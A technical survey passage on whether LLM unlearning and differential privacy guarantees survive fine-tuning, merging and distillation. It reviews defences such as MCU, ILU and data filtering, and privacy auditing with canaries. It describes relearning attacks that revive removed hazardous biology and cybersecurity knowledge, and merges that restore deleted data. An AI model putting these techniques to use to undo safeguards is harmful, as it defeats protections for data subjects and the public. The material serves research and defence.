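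*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why training on text about other people can recover suppressed content. Training on one text also changes the probability of another, by an amount that depends on how much the two texts' gradients overlap. If a harmless text overlaps more with the forgotten content than with the answers that replaced it, training on the harmless text makes the forgotten content more likely. The theory covers gradient ascent and NPO, but only for content that the model learned in fine-tuning, since its assumptions do not hold for pretraining.

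Yoon and colleagues found that sentence form matters more than topic when fine-tuning undoes unlearning. They measured how training changed the unlearned model's weights, and training on questions with the same form as the forgotten ones moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the shared directions more precisely in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the internal representations of the forget set in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and found, using principal component analysis, that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the representations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the representations little along the many minor directions, but relearning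 reversed a much smaller share of that change.

They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along direction k that fine-tuning reverses in T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the representations along that direction, and c is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, fine-tuning that reverses 90% of the change along the dominant direction reverses only about 2% along the minor one. Dominant directions represent what many texts have in common, so fine-tuning on almost any related text causes changes along them. The derivation treats the model as linear near its starting weights and assumes that the fine-tuning text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

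Their defence, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss, so training mostly has to change the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, which fine-tunes the model on four-fifths of the unlearned facts and then asks it about the rest. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of some of the model's layers away from their original values. They combined it with two earlier techniques, CIR, which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains the model so that unlearning survives small changes to the weights. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after relearning, in per cent, where guessing gives 25.

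| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Combining CIR and MCU keeps accuracy after fine-tuning close to guessing, and lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most about one point, from 65.1. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU without CIR helps by one to four points, and SAM does better than MCU on cybersecurity. The test sets are small, with about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so a three-point difference is about one question.

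Even if the theory is right, making the change in minor directions only delays its reversal. The number of steps needed to reverse a change is inversely proportional to the variance, so a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that related text also gives too weak and inconsistent a signal to restore the minor directions at all. That would make the defence stronger against this kind of fine-tuning, but the weights could still contain information about the removed facts.

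### Preparing for later fine-tuning

A developer can also anticipate fine-tuning while unlearning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty that makes the unlearned model less sensitive to training on some unrelated dataset, such as school mathematics problems. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), minimizes

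L_unlearn + λ · (dL_D/dw at w = 1)²

L_D is the model's error on the unrelated dataset, w is a number that multiplies the model's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if slightly scaling the outputs up or down would not reduce the error on the mathematics problems. A zero penalty removes one reason for mathematics training to change the model. But fine-tuning can change billions of weights in other ways, so the penalty cannot guarantee that the unlearning survives.

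ILU worked surprisingly well against unrelated fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, and then fine-tuned it separately on six ordinary tasks, including mathematics, sorting news articles and judging film reviews. The original model answered 64% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. RMU lowered this score to 32%, but it averaged 58% during later fine-tuning. With ILU added, the score was 32% before fine-tuning and averaged 35% during it, even though the penalty had used only the mathematics problems. The model learned the new tasks about as well as before.

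Another experiment tested unlearning of training text itself, using BBC news articles. The original model had a verbatim memorization score of 58.4. NPO reduced it to 2.5, but fine-tuning on common-sense questions brought it back to 57.3. With ILU, the score stayed at 0 after every kind of fine-tuning. However, the score is based on word overlap, and even a model that had never seen the articles should score above 0, so ILU may have left the model unable to write normally about them.

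ILU protects less well when somebody fine-tunes on the forget set. After one pass over 60 forget-set examples, the RMU model answered 64% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, as many as the original model. Accuracy was 46% with ILU and 40% with SAM. Wang and colleagues did not run this test on a reference model, so some of the increase may be new learning.

ILU adds a moderate amount of computation. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, NPO took 15 minutes and NPO with ILU took 118. TAR, a rival method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, gave the same average protection against the six tasks but took 7,442 minutes, about five days.

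### Maximizing the relearning delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slow relearning the explicit goal. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up, over all the steps, how far its error is above the lowest possible error. A model that relearns slowly gets a high total, which they call the relearning convergence delay. They prove that

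delay ≤ κ · (starting error − lowest possible error)

Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the error on the forget set. When κ is large, the error is shaped like a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent can be very slow. Their method is designed to increase both factors on the right. Gradient ascent on the forget set raises the starting error, and mixing random numbers into the weights at each step is meant to raise κ. A retain term keeps the model useful. The mixing shrinks the weights and adds noise, much like the method of Koloskova and colleagues, but it doesn't provide an ε.

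The theorem gives an upper limit on the delay, but a developer needs a lower limit. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its error on the forget set is ½(1,000,000 · a² + b²). Then κ is a million, so the bound allows a very long delay. But if unlearning has only moved a from 0 to 1 and left b at 0, the model relearns everything in the first step of gradient descent, because the step size used in the theorem returns a to exactly 0.

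The theorem also assumes that the error is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys), which is generally not true of neural networks. It requires fine-tuning to use plain gradient descent with a particular step size, but people usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight.

The choice of optimizer mattered in Tran and Woo's experiments, which used only image models. On image classifiers trained with gradient descent, their method delayed relearning for a long time and kept accuracy close to that of a retrained model. They then added components of the method to two existing ways of removing nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and measured relearning with Adam. Relearning became faster in all six combinations, which Tran and Woo think is due to Adam's behaviour. Developers cannot choose which optimizer a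 third party will use, so a delay measured with one optimizer does not guarantee a delay with another.

### Leaving the data out of pretraining

The defences so far all start from a model that has already learned the unwanted content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

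A model trained this way is close to the reference model for unlearning a topic, except for relevant documents the filter missed and harmless ones it removed, so it should show how a model behaves when it really lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the excluded topic. They found this resistance to be more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after training, and saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

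The results after harmless fine-tuning are more relevant to promises about data. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the excluded topic did not change. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the representations of unwanted material, quickly regained its knowledge of the topic. This is consistent with the idea that harmless text can revive suppressed knowledge but cannot supply knowledge that was never there.

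The resistance to fine-tuning on the topic itself is harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good fine-tuning data to be harder to get than computing power. They also point out that such tests measure only the attacks tried, so a better attack might succeed sooner.

Filtering also has limits unrelated to relearning. The filtered models could still use the excluded information when it appeared in the prompt. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful text did not reliably stop models from being toxic or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that occur in a small share of documents, because a model can pick up a general tendency from many kinds of text.

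### No information, but fast relearning

Rosati and colleagues prove that a model can relearn excluded data quickly even if its weights contain no information about that data. Information here means what someone could find out about the excluded data by examining the weights. The speed of relearning depends instead on how the model's outputs change when training adjusts the weights. Training on other data may already have given the model almost everything it needs to learn the excluded data quickly.

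The proof uses a model with one weight, a, whose output is a · x. The input x is either +1 or −1, and the task is to return x. Suppose the developer left all examples of the task out of training, so a is still 0. The output is then always 0, and neither the output nor the weight contains any trace of the task, unlike the earlier example in which the weight's sign encoded a secret. But one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly.

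A model with a second weight, b, and output a · b · x can contain no information about the task and yet learn it either in one step or never, depending on its weights. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, and one step again teaches the model the task. If both weights are 0, the output is also always 0, but gradient descent never changes either weight, because adjusting one has no effect while the other is 0. Knowing only that a model contains no information about the task is therefore not enough to guarantee that relearning will take more than one step.

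Rosati and colleagues also tested this on a language model with 160 million weights. They tried different versions of a new final layer, all with outputs that initially carried no information about the correct labels, and found that they learned the task at quite different speeds. In another experiment, they kept the amount of training on a task fixed and varied when it took place. The later a model had trained on the task, the faster it generally relearned it.

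When Rosati and colleagues re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models, the measured advantage of filtering depended on how the weights were represented, although the representation did not affect the models' answers. The re-test covered about 300 steps of fine-tuning, so it does not directly contradict the results at 10,000 steps. But it means a difference in relearning speed cannot simply be credited to the missing data. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering or unlearning may slow relearning in practice. To guarantee a delay, however, a developer would also need to prove a limit on how much progress any permitted kind of fine-tuning can make.

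A promise that data left no trace in a model is therefore a claim about the data, unlike a promise that an ability is slow to relearn. Suppose a developer leaves a patient's letters out of the training data, and one of them contains an account number that appears nowhere else. Nobody can recover the number from the model, however they fine-tune it, unless they already have the number from another source. This holds even if the model would quickly memorize the letter when given a copy. If the developer instead leaves out texts about a toxin, anyone with a textbook can teach the model about it, and how long that takes depends on what else the model knows and how they train it.

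## What do merging and distillation carry over from the original model?

Fine-tuning changes one released model, while merging combines it with a second model that may have been trained on the same data under a weaker guarantee. Distillation trains a new model that may share no weights with the original. In both merging and distillation, a guarantee for the base model covers the result only if nothing else in the process depends on the protected data.

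### Averaging the weights of two models

Let a and b be the weights of two parent models. The simplest merge is

w = λ · a + (1 − λ) · b

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. How much w can reveal about a record depends on which of the parents trained on it.

Suppose the developer of model a trained on the record with ε = 2, and nobody used the record to train model b. Merging the models is then post-processing of a, so ε stays at 2. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply this to several organizations that privately fine-tune copies of one base model. If their datasets have no records in common, the merged model has the largest of their ε values, not the sum. The guarantee does not cover the base model's training data, which the researchers treat as public.

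However, differentially private models lose much of their accuracy when merged. Liu and colleagues trained eight image classifiers at ε = 4, which averaged 79.7% accuracy on their own tasks. Averaging their weights reduced this to 46.0%, and the best existing merging rule they tested reached 57.5%. They raised that to 62.1% by keeping each classifier close to the base model during training and making it tolerate small changes to its weights. Stricter privacy reduced accuracy further, with the same existing rule reaching 62.0% at ε = 8 but only 46.1% at ε = 1.

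If both parents trained on the record, one with ε = 2 and the other with ε = 3, the composition rule gives ε = 5 for the pair, and therefore for anything computed from the pair. Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, prove that no smaller total can be guaranteed from the parents' privacy parameters alone. An average can reveal as much as both models together. For example, if a certain weight is either 0 or 10 in the first parent and either 0 or 1 in the second, an equal average is 0, 0.5, 5 or 5.5, and each of these values identifies both parents' weights.

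Yin and colleagues obtain a better bound for independent DP-SGD runs, because the merged weights contain the noise of both. If the two runs use the same settings, their formula gives the merged model a privacy loss of 1/(λ² + (1 − λ)²) times that of one run, on a scale where the losses of separate releases add up. The factor is 2 for an equal merge, the same as releasing both models, and about 1.22 for a 90/10 merge. The analysis assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, which is impractical for a large language model. The advantage over releasing both models also disappears if the parent models are public, as they usually are on Hugging Face, because anyone can then examine both directly.

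If b's developer trained on the record without differential privacy, no bound remains, however small b's share of the merge. Anyone who has a and knows λ can compute

b = (w − λ · a) / (1 − λ)

so even a merge with only 1% of b contains all of b, apart from rounding. Yin and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose a deterministic merging rule has to work for every pair of training algorithms, and both parents have the same δ. The rule cannot promise a lower ε than the less private parent's unless it ignores that parent altogether. Most models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, so somebody who merges two of them often cannot tell whether any guarantee is left.

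### Bringing removed data back

Merging can also undo a removal. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights and u the change that unlearning made, so the unlearned model is θ₀ + u. Somebody else fine-tuned the original before the removal and obtained θ₀ + d. An equal merge of the two is

½(θ₀ + u) + ½(θ₀ + d) = θ₀ + ½u + ½d

which keeps only half of the unlearning. For example, suppose a model recites a phone number whenever a certain weight is above 0. The weight is 1 in the original, and unlearning lowers it to −0.5. A derivative that someone fine-tuned on recipes still has it at 1. In an equal merge the weight is 0.25, and the model recites the number again. In a merge that is three-quarters unlearned model the weight is −0.125, so the number stays hidden.

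A certificate of removal doesn't prevent this, because the recipe model depends on the original weights. Whoever merges the models may have no interest in the phone number and may not know that one parent model predates the number's removal.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether removed data returns when an unlearned language model is merged with a derivative of the original. The indirect evidence is mixed. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people commonly merge a fine-tuned model with its base to recover skills lost in fine-tuning, such as following instructions. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models keep more of the base model's knowledge when their weights stay closer to it. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that averaging Qwen 2.5 with its programming version did not reduce forgetting, perhaps because their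 weights differed too much.

Unlearned models usually stay closer to the original than models that have had long fine-tuning. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found this for image generators, and the small learning rates used in unlearning also keep language models close to the original. Merging is therefore more likely to restore unlearned content than to restore a skill lost in long fine-tuning, but this needs to be tested.

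Some developers use merging to make a model unlearn unwanted material. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes the method, in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on that material and subtract the resulting change from the original weights. Anyone who obtains that change can reverse the unlearning by adding it back.

### What merged models still remember

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, measured memorization before and after a merge. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of them shared by all three, and averaged the weights. Their score compares an article's probability under the original GPT-2 with its probability under the fine-tuned or merged model. It is 1 for the original and falls as a model memorizes more.

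| Model | Articles only parent A saw | Articles all parents saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parent A | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Parent B | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| Merge of A, B and C | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Merging reduced memorization of articles that only one parent was trained on and hardly affected memorization of the shared ones. Zaman and colleagues suggest splitting a dataset, training a model on each part and merging the models, so that the merged model retains less of the personal information found in only one part. But 0.66 is still far below the 1.50 of a model fine-tuned on other articles. A membership test would probably still identify many of parent A's articles, even if the merged model no longer reproduces them.

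This result is discouraging for guarantees about a base model's training data. All descendants of a base model share its pretraining, so if this pattern holds, merging two of them should weaken what they retain from that data very little.

*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) also found, in image models, that merging weakens knowledge that only one parent had. But merging can make private data easier to extract. In *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025), Guo, Shi and colleagues merged small language models with a parent built to leak personal data. For a Llama model trained on the Enron emails, prompting with the text before a personal detail recovered 17.4% of the details before the merge and 10.9% after. But asking the model to fill in a masked detail recovered 3.5% before the merge and 6.8% after, and using instructions that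 the leaking parent had been trained to follow recovered 27.4% after.

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on different subjects, such as art and geography, and merged them. They then used a membership score to distinguish questions on those subjects from questions on others, and got an AUC of about 0.61. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test compared whole subjects, so it does not show whether anyone could identify a single record.

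### Students of a private teacher

A student trained on the outputs of a differentially private teacher has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the teacher, by post-processing, whether it learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities. This holds only if the prompts, the student's starting weights and any other training text don't depend on the protected data. As with fine-tuning, a third party may still use web pages that also appear in the teacher's training set, as long as it obtained them independently of that set.

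A developer who prompts a teacher with the private texts is using the data a second time. Suppose a teacher has learned nothing from a hospital's letters and answers "OK" to everything, so its ε is 0, the strongest possible guarantee. If the developer prompts it with the letters and trains a student on the letters and the answers, the student may still memorize the letters. If the developer instead trained the student with DP-SGD, with ε = 1 for the letters, a teacher with ε = 2 and its student would together have ε = 3.

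### Membership and memorized text in students

Teachers trained without differential privacy have no ε guarantee to pass on. Some developers have still hoped that distilling on public prompts would protect a teacher's private data, because the student never sees that data. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, using 11,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They fine-tuned the teachers on one half and used the other half to distil the students, after checking that the halves had no duplicates.

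Attacks on the students could still identify examples the teachers had trained on, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the best attack on each teacher. Random guessing scores 0.5, so attacks on the students kept very roughly a third to three-quarters of the advantage over guessing that attacks on the teachers had. These teachers had strongly memorized a small dataset, so students of a model that saw each text once may leak less. Smaller students leaked less but were also less useful.

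The students also reproduced 11.35% of the examples that their teachers had memorized. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.9%. Most of the difference comes from what the two teams counted.

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia teacher model with 12 billion weights on a million short web texts, then used the same texts to distill it into a student with 1.4 billion weights. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on those texts without distillation. They counted a text as memorized if it passed the standard extraction test, with an exact match on 50 tokens. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

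| Family | Student | Student-sized model, ordinary training | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

The student reproduced only 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 texts that the Pythia teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not. The teacher and the ordinary small model had both memorized 676 of the student's 706 memorized texts. These shared texts tend to be repetitive, predictable and easy to compress.

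Zhang and colleagues did not subtract texts that a small model would have memorized anyway, so their figure of 11.35% probably includes some of them. Without that subtraction, the Pythia student reproduced 694 of the teacher's 3,327 memorized texts, or 21%. Extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a supplied passage, where the prompt often reveals much of the answer. Membership inference worked best on other tasks, such as creative writing.

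Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher's data from the student, but Borkar and colleagues used that data as prompts. The 18 texts may therefore have reached the student directly, so their experiment cannot show how much text passes through the teacher alone. It does show that distilling on private text leads to less memorization than ordinary training on it.

The training target probably explains much of this. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 1, while training a student to match the teacher's probabilities sets a lower target wherever the teacher's prediction is uncertain. Borkar and colleagues also flattened the teacher's probabilities with a temperature of 2, which turns a hundredfold preference for one token over another into a tenfold one. Higher temperatures reduced memorization further. Students trained on text generated by the teacher inherited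 2.7 times as many of its hard-to-memorize texts as students trained on its probabilities. Someone who can only collect a closed model's answers has to train on generated text, the riskier method.

Lower extraction rates do not mean better protection against membership inference. Borkar and colleagues mention an earlier study in which lower temperatures protected against membership inference better than higher ones. They also cite work on machine translation in which students usually inherited their teacher's memorized text.

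*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared 12 published teacher-student pairs. Membership tests were about equally accurate on both, but they correctly flagged more members when applied to the students. They must therefore also have wrongly flagged more non-members, so the students may have shifted the scores past a fixed threshold. The non-members were also texts published after the models, so a test could have detected their date rather than whether they were in the training data. Cui and colleagues also assumed that each student had in effect trained on its teacher's data, so they cannot tell what a student inherited from its teacher and what it learned directly from the data.

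### When the teacher sees the private record

In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student generates its own answers and the teacher provides its own probabilities at each token. The developer may include a correct answer in the teacher's input but not in the student's. For example, the teacher's input might include a doctor's confidential notes, while the student's has only the description of the case.

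In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a student reveals which records its teacher was trained on. They trained 15 students on mathematics, medical questions and programming. The usual test, which checks the probability the student assigns to the correct answer, was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.516 for one of the mathematics models. Lu and colleagues instead had the student write new answers and compared its token probabilities with those of eight models trained without the record. This test had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing test on each student. Most of the improvement came from using new answers, since the best existing test reached 0.826 when applied to the same answers.

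This is consistent with the low extraction rates, because a student can reveal that its teacher used a record without being able to reproduce it. It is not evidence about the teacher's own training data, because the leaked records entered during distillation. A differentially private teacher would therefore not have protected them. The attacker needs the record itself, similar data for training the comparison models, and knowledge of how the developer trained the student. An auditor is more likely to meet these requirements than a casual user.

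### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation loses some of what a teacher's weights contain, and developers can use this loss to make unlearning harder to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the reference model's probabilities in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

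Both students gave almost the same outputs as the reference model. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, because its weights still held traces of Korean that its outputs did not show. The student that had started from random weights could only have learned what the reference model's outputs contained, and it took about as long as the reference model to learn Korean.

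A developer who wants to unlearn something usually has no reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had unlearned Korean through gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, or a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Students with random starting weights relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without it. The result depends on the teacher, as a test on removing multiplication and division showed. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its student resisted relearning less well than the others.

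Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. In the tests on Korean and arithmetic, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. The developer also has to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

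The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2 2B, which then relearned it more slowly in all their tests. But the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 4.9%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

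Starting the student from random weights should also help protect against merging. Liu and colleagues note that averaging two models can fail when their weights do not correspond to each other, and a new student's weights generally won't correspond to the original's. A student that starts from a lightly damaged copy of the original has less of this protection.

None of this provides a formal guarantee. A teacher's outputs can contain traces too small for any test to detect. The single-weight model described earlier outputs about ±0.0000027, and the sign is the secret. A student that matched this output exactly would copy the secret. For Gemma, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so the student began with the unlearned weights multiplied by 0.75. Anyone could reverse that step, and there is no proof that the repair afterwards removes what was left.

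The experiments also tested the removal of abilities rather than individual records. Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled text that included the Korean documents, which does little harm if the teacher no longer predicts Korean. But if the forget set consists of patients' letters, prompting with them uses the data again, and *Leaky Students* shows that such use can leave detectable traces. To remove the letters, a developer would have to leave them out of the distillation text and start the student from weights that never depended on them. The student would then inherit a certificate of removal if the teacher had one.

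## Can testing stand in for a proof?

Most developers have neither a finite ε nor a certificate of removal, so the evidence for their promises is that attacks have failed. One successful attack refutes a promise that no attack can succeed, but failed attacks cannot prove it, because each shows only that one method did not work on the records tested. A third party who fine-tunes the model can use any method on any record.

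### How an attack limits ε from below

Differential privacy limits the share of members that any membership test can find. If a test finds a share TPR of the members (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the non-members, that limit rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer who claims ε = 2 for that model has made a mistake in the proof or the code, because ε = 2 would allow the attack to find at most 0.74% of members. *ContextLeak* (2025) also computes ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) and takes the larger of the two values. The second value is only 0.05 in this example, but it can be the larger one when an attack misses almost no members.

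The two rates are estimates, so *SnapAudit* (2025) replaces them with a lower confidence limit for TPR and an upper one for FPR. If the 5% came from 50 of 1,000 members and the 0.1% from 10 of 10,000 non-members, the 95% limits are about 3.9% and 0.17%, which lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 3.1.

The rates are defined over many training runs, about half of which include the record. Pretraining a large model a thousand times is impractical, so some newer audits use a single run, randomly include or exclude each of many test records, and adjust the statistics for having only one run.

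The measured bound is usually well below the proven ε. For a guarantee of ε = 4, *UniAud* (2025) gives typical measured bounds of about 1.3 for attacks that see only outputs and about 2.2 for attacks with access to the model's internals. The gap may exist because the proof is pessimistic or because the attacks are weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) suggests that weak attacks explain a good part of it, so a low audit result may mostly reflect the attack used. Optimizing the planted images raised the measured bound for image classifiers several-fold, although the gain was less consistent at ε = 1.

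### Planted records

Auditors call a planted record a canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write odd but mostly readable emails. They planted 3,000 of them in fine-tuning data, repeated 1, 3, 10 or 30 times, and kept another 3,000 out for comparison. In one test, they planted each email once and trained with clipping and so little noise that the formal guarantee offered almost no protection. Only the new canaries exceeded the team's alarm level, which corresponds to finding 75% of the records used in training while wrongly flagging 25% of those left out. An auditor using any older type of canary would have passed this model. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit necessary but often insufficient.

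In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with 1 to 50 copies of each. They prompted the models with the text that came before each value. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B produced 16% of the values with 5 copies and 95% of those with 20. VaultGemma produced 46% of those with 50 copies, since its guarantee does not cover fine-tuning data. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, they used the same 50 values at every number of copies, and the share extracted rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at 5 and 90% at 10.

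With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded. For a value with 50 copies, the simple group rule gives ε = 250, which guarantees nothing, so the test is the only evidence that such a value is protected. But the noise also kept the models from learning much else. VaultGemma scored 32% on a three-choice language task, which is no better than guessing. Noor and colleagues warn against treating zero successful extractions as proof that extraction is impossible.

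A canary also has to be hard to guess, because extracting an easy one does not refute a differential privacy guarantee. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove exactly how far differential privacy limits extraction for a secret of given difficulty. At ε = 4, a secret that anyone could guess one time in 50 can be extracted 98% of the time without violating the guarantee. In their test on a small model trained at ε = 4, guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32% of the canaries that were easier to guess than about 1 in 545, and none of the 39 harder ones.

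Canaries can affect one another too. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that adding more of them to fine-tuning data can greatly increase how strongly a model memorizes, which makes it hard to generalize from canaries to real records. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found little interference between different kinds of planted text in pretraining, but the planted text made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. In Mitchell and colleagues' main experiments, canaries replaced 6.4% of the training data, so interference is probably a bigger worry in audits of fine-tuning.

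### What zero hits show

If an attack works on a share p of records, the chance that it fails on all n randomly chosen records is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero hits in a million passages, roughly the size of VaultGemma's memorization test, therefore rule out a rate above 3 per million with 95% confidence. Che and colleagues found zero hits in 39, which rules out only rates above 7.4%.

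A rate of three per million would still allow about 38,000 extractable sequences among the 12.7 billion in VaultGemma's training mixture.

The limit is also an average over the sampled text. Suppose one sequence in ten million is a letter from a certain clinic, which makes about 1,270 letters in a corpus of that size. A random sample of a million sequences has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so the test would probably miss them even if the model could reproduce every letter. Heavily repeated text is easy to miss for the same reason, as Diwan and colleagues' results for VaultGemma showed. A tester interested in rare or repeated text has to sample it separately, and the 3/n limit then applies to each sample on its own.

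The number of attempts can also be misleading. Only 80 of Noor and colleagues' 800 values had 50 copies. With four models and three training runs each, that makes 960 attempts, which would rule out extraction rates above 0.3% if the attempts were independent. But a value that is hard to extract from one model may be hard to extract from all of them. In the worst case, there are only 80 independent attempts, which rule out only rates above 3.7%.

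None of these limits applies to a different attack, such as fine-tuning the model before prompting it. No realistic number of tests could confirm a differential privacy guarantee either. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a probability over training runs, so confirming it for even one kind of failure would take about 27 billion runs.

### The matched relearning test

For removal, the strongest available test compares the unlearned model with a reference model under the same fine-tuning:

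1. Split the forget set at random into two parts whose contents do not reveal each other.
2. Fine-tune both models on the first part, with the same order of examples, optimizer and learning rate.
3. Every few steps, test both models on the second part and compare the scores.
4. Repeat with other fine-tuning data, including harmless text, and with other settings.

If the unlearned model recovers the second part faster, it has probably retained something. The split matters because some tests teach the model the information they are meant to detect, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They recommend adding as little new information as possible during a test.

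The reference model matters just as much. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers retrained without ever seeing a certain category recognized none of its pictures at first. After an existing relearning attack, they recognized between 39% and 86%, depending on the category. Classifiers that had unlearned the category through further fine-tuning recognized 33% to 92% after the same attack. Without the retrained models for comparison, those scores would have looked like proof that unlearning had failed.

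An unlearned model can also recover more slowly than the retrained model it is compared with. *UNO* (2025) trained image generators for 50 steps on 20 forgotten examples. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Slow recovery may be welcome, but it is also a sign that the model differs from a retrained one, and an outsider may be able to detect the difference.

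Two unlearned models are hard to compare after an attack if their accuracy on the forget set differed before it. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved each model at many points during unlearning and compared versions that started with equal accuracy.
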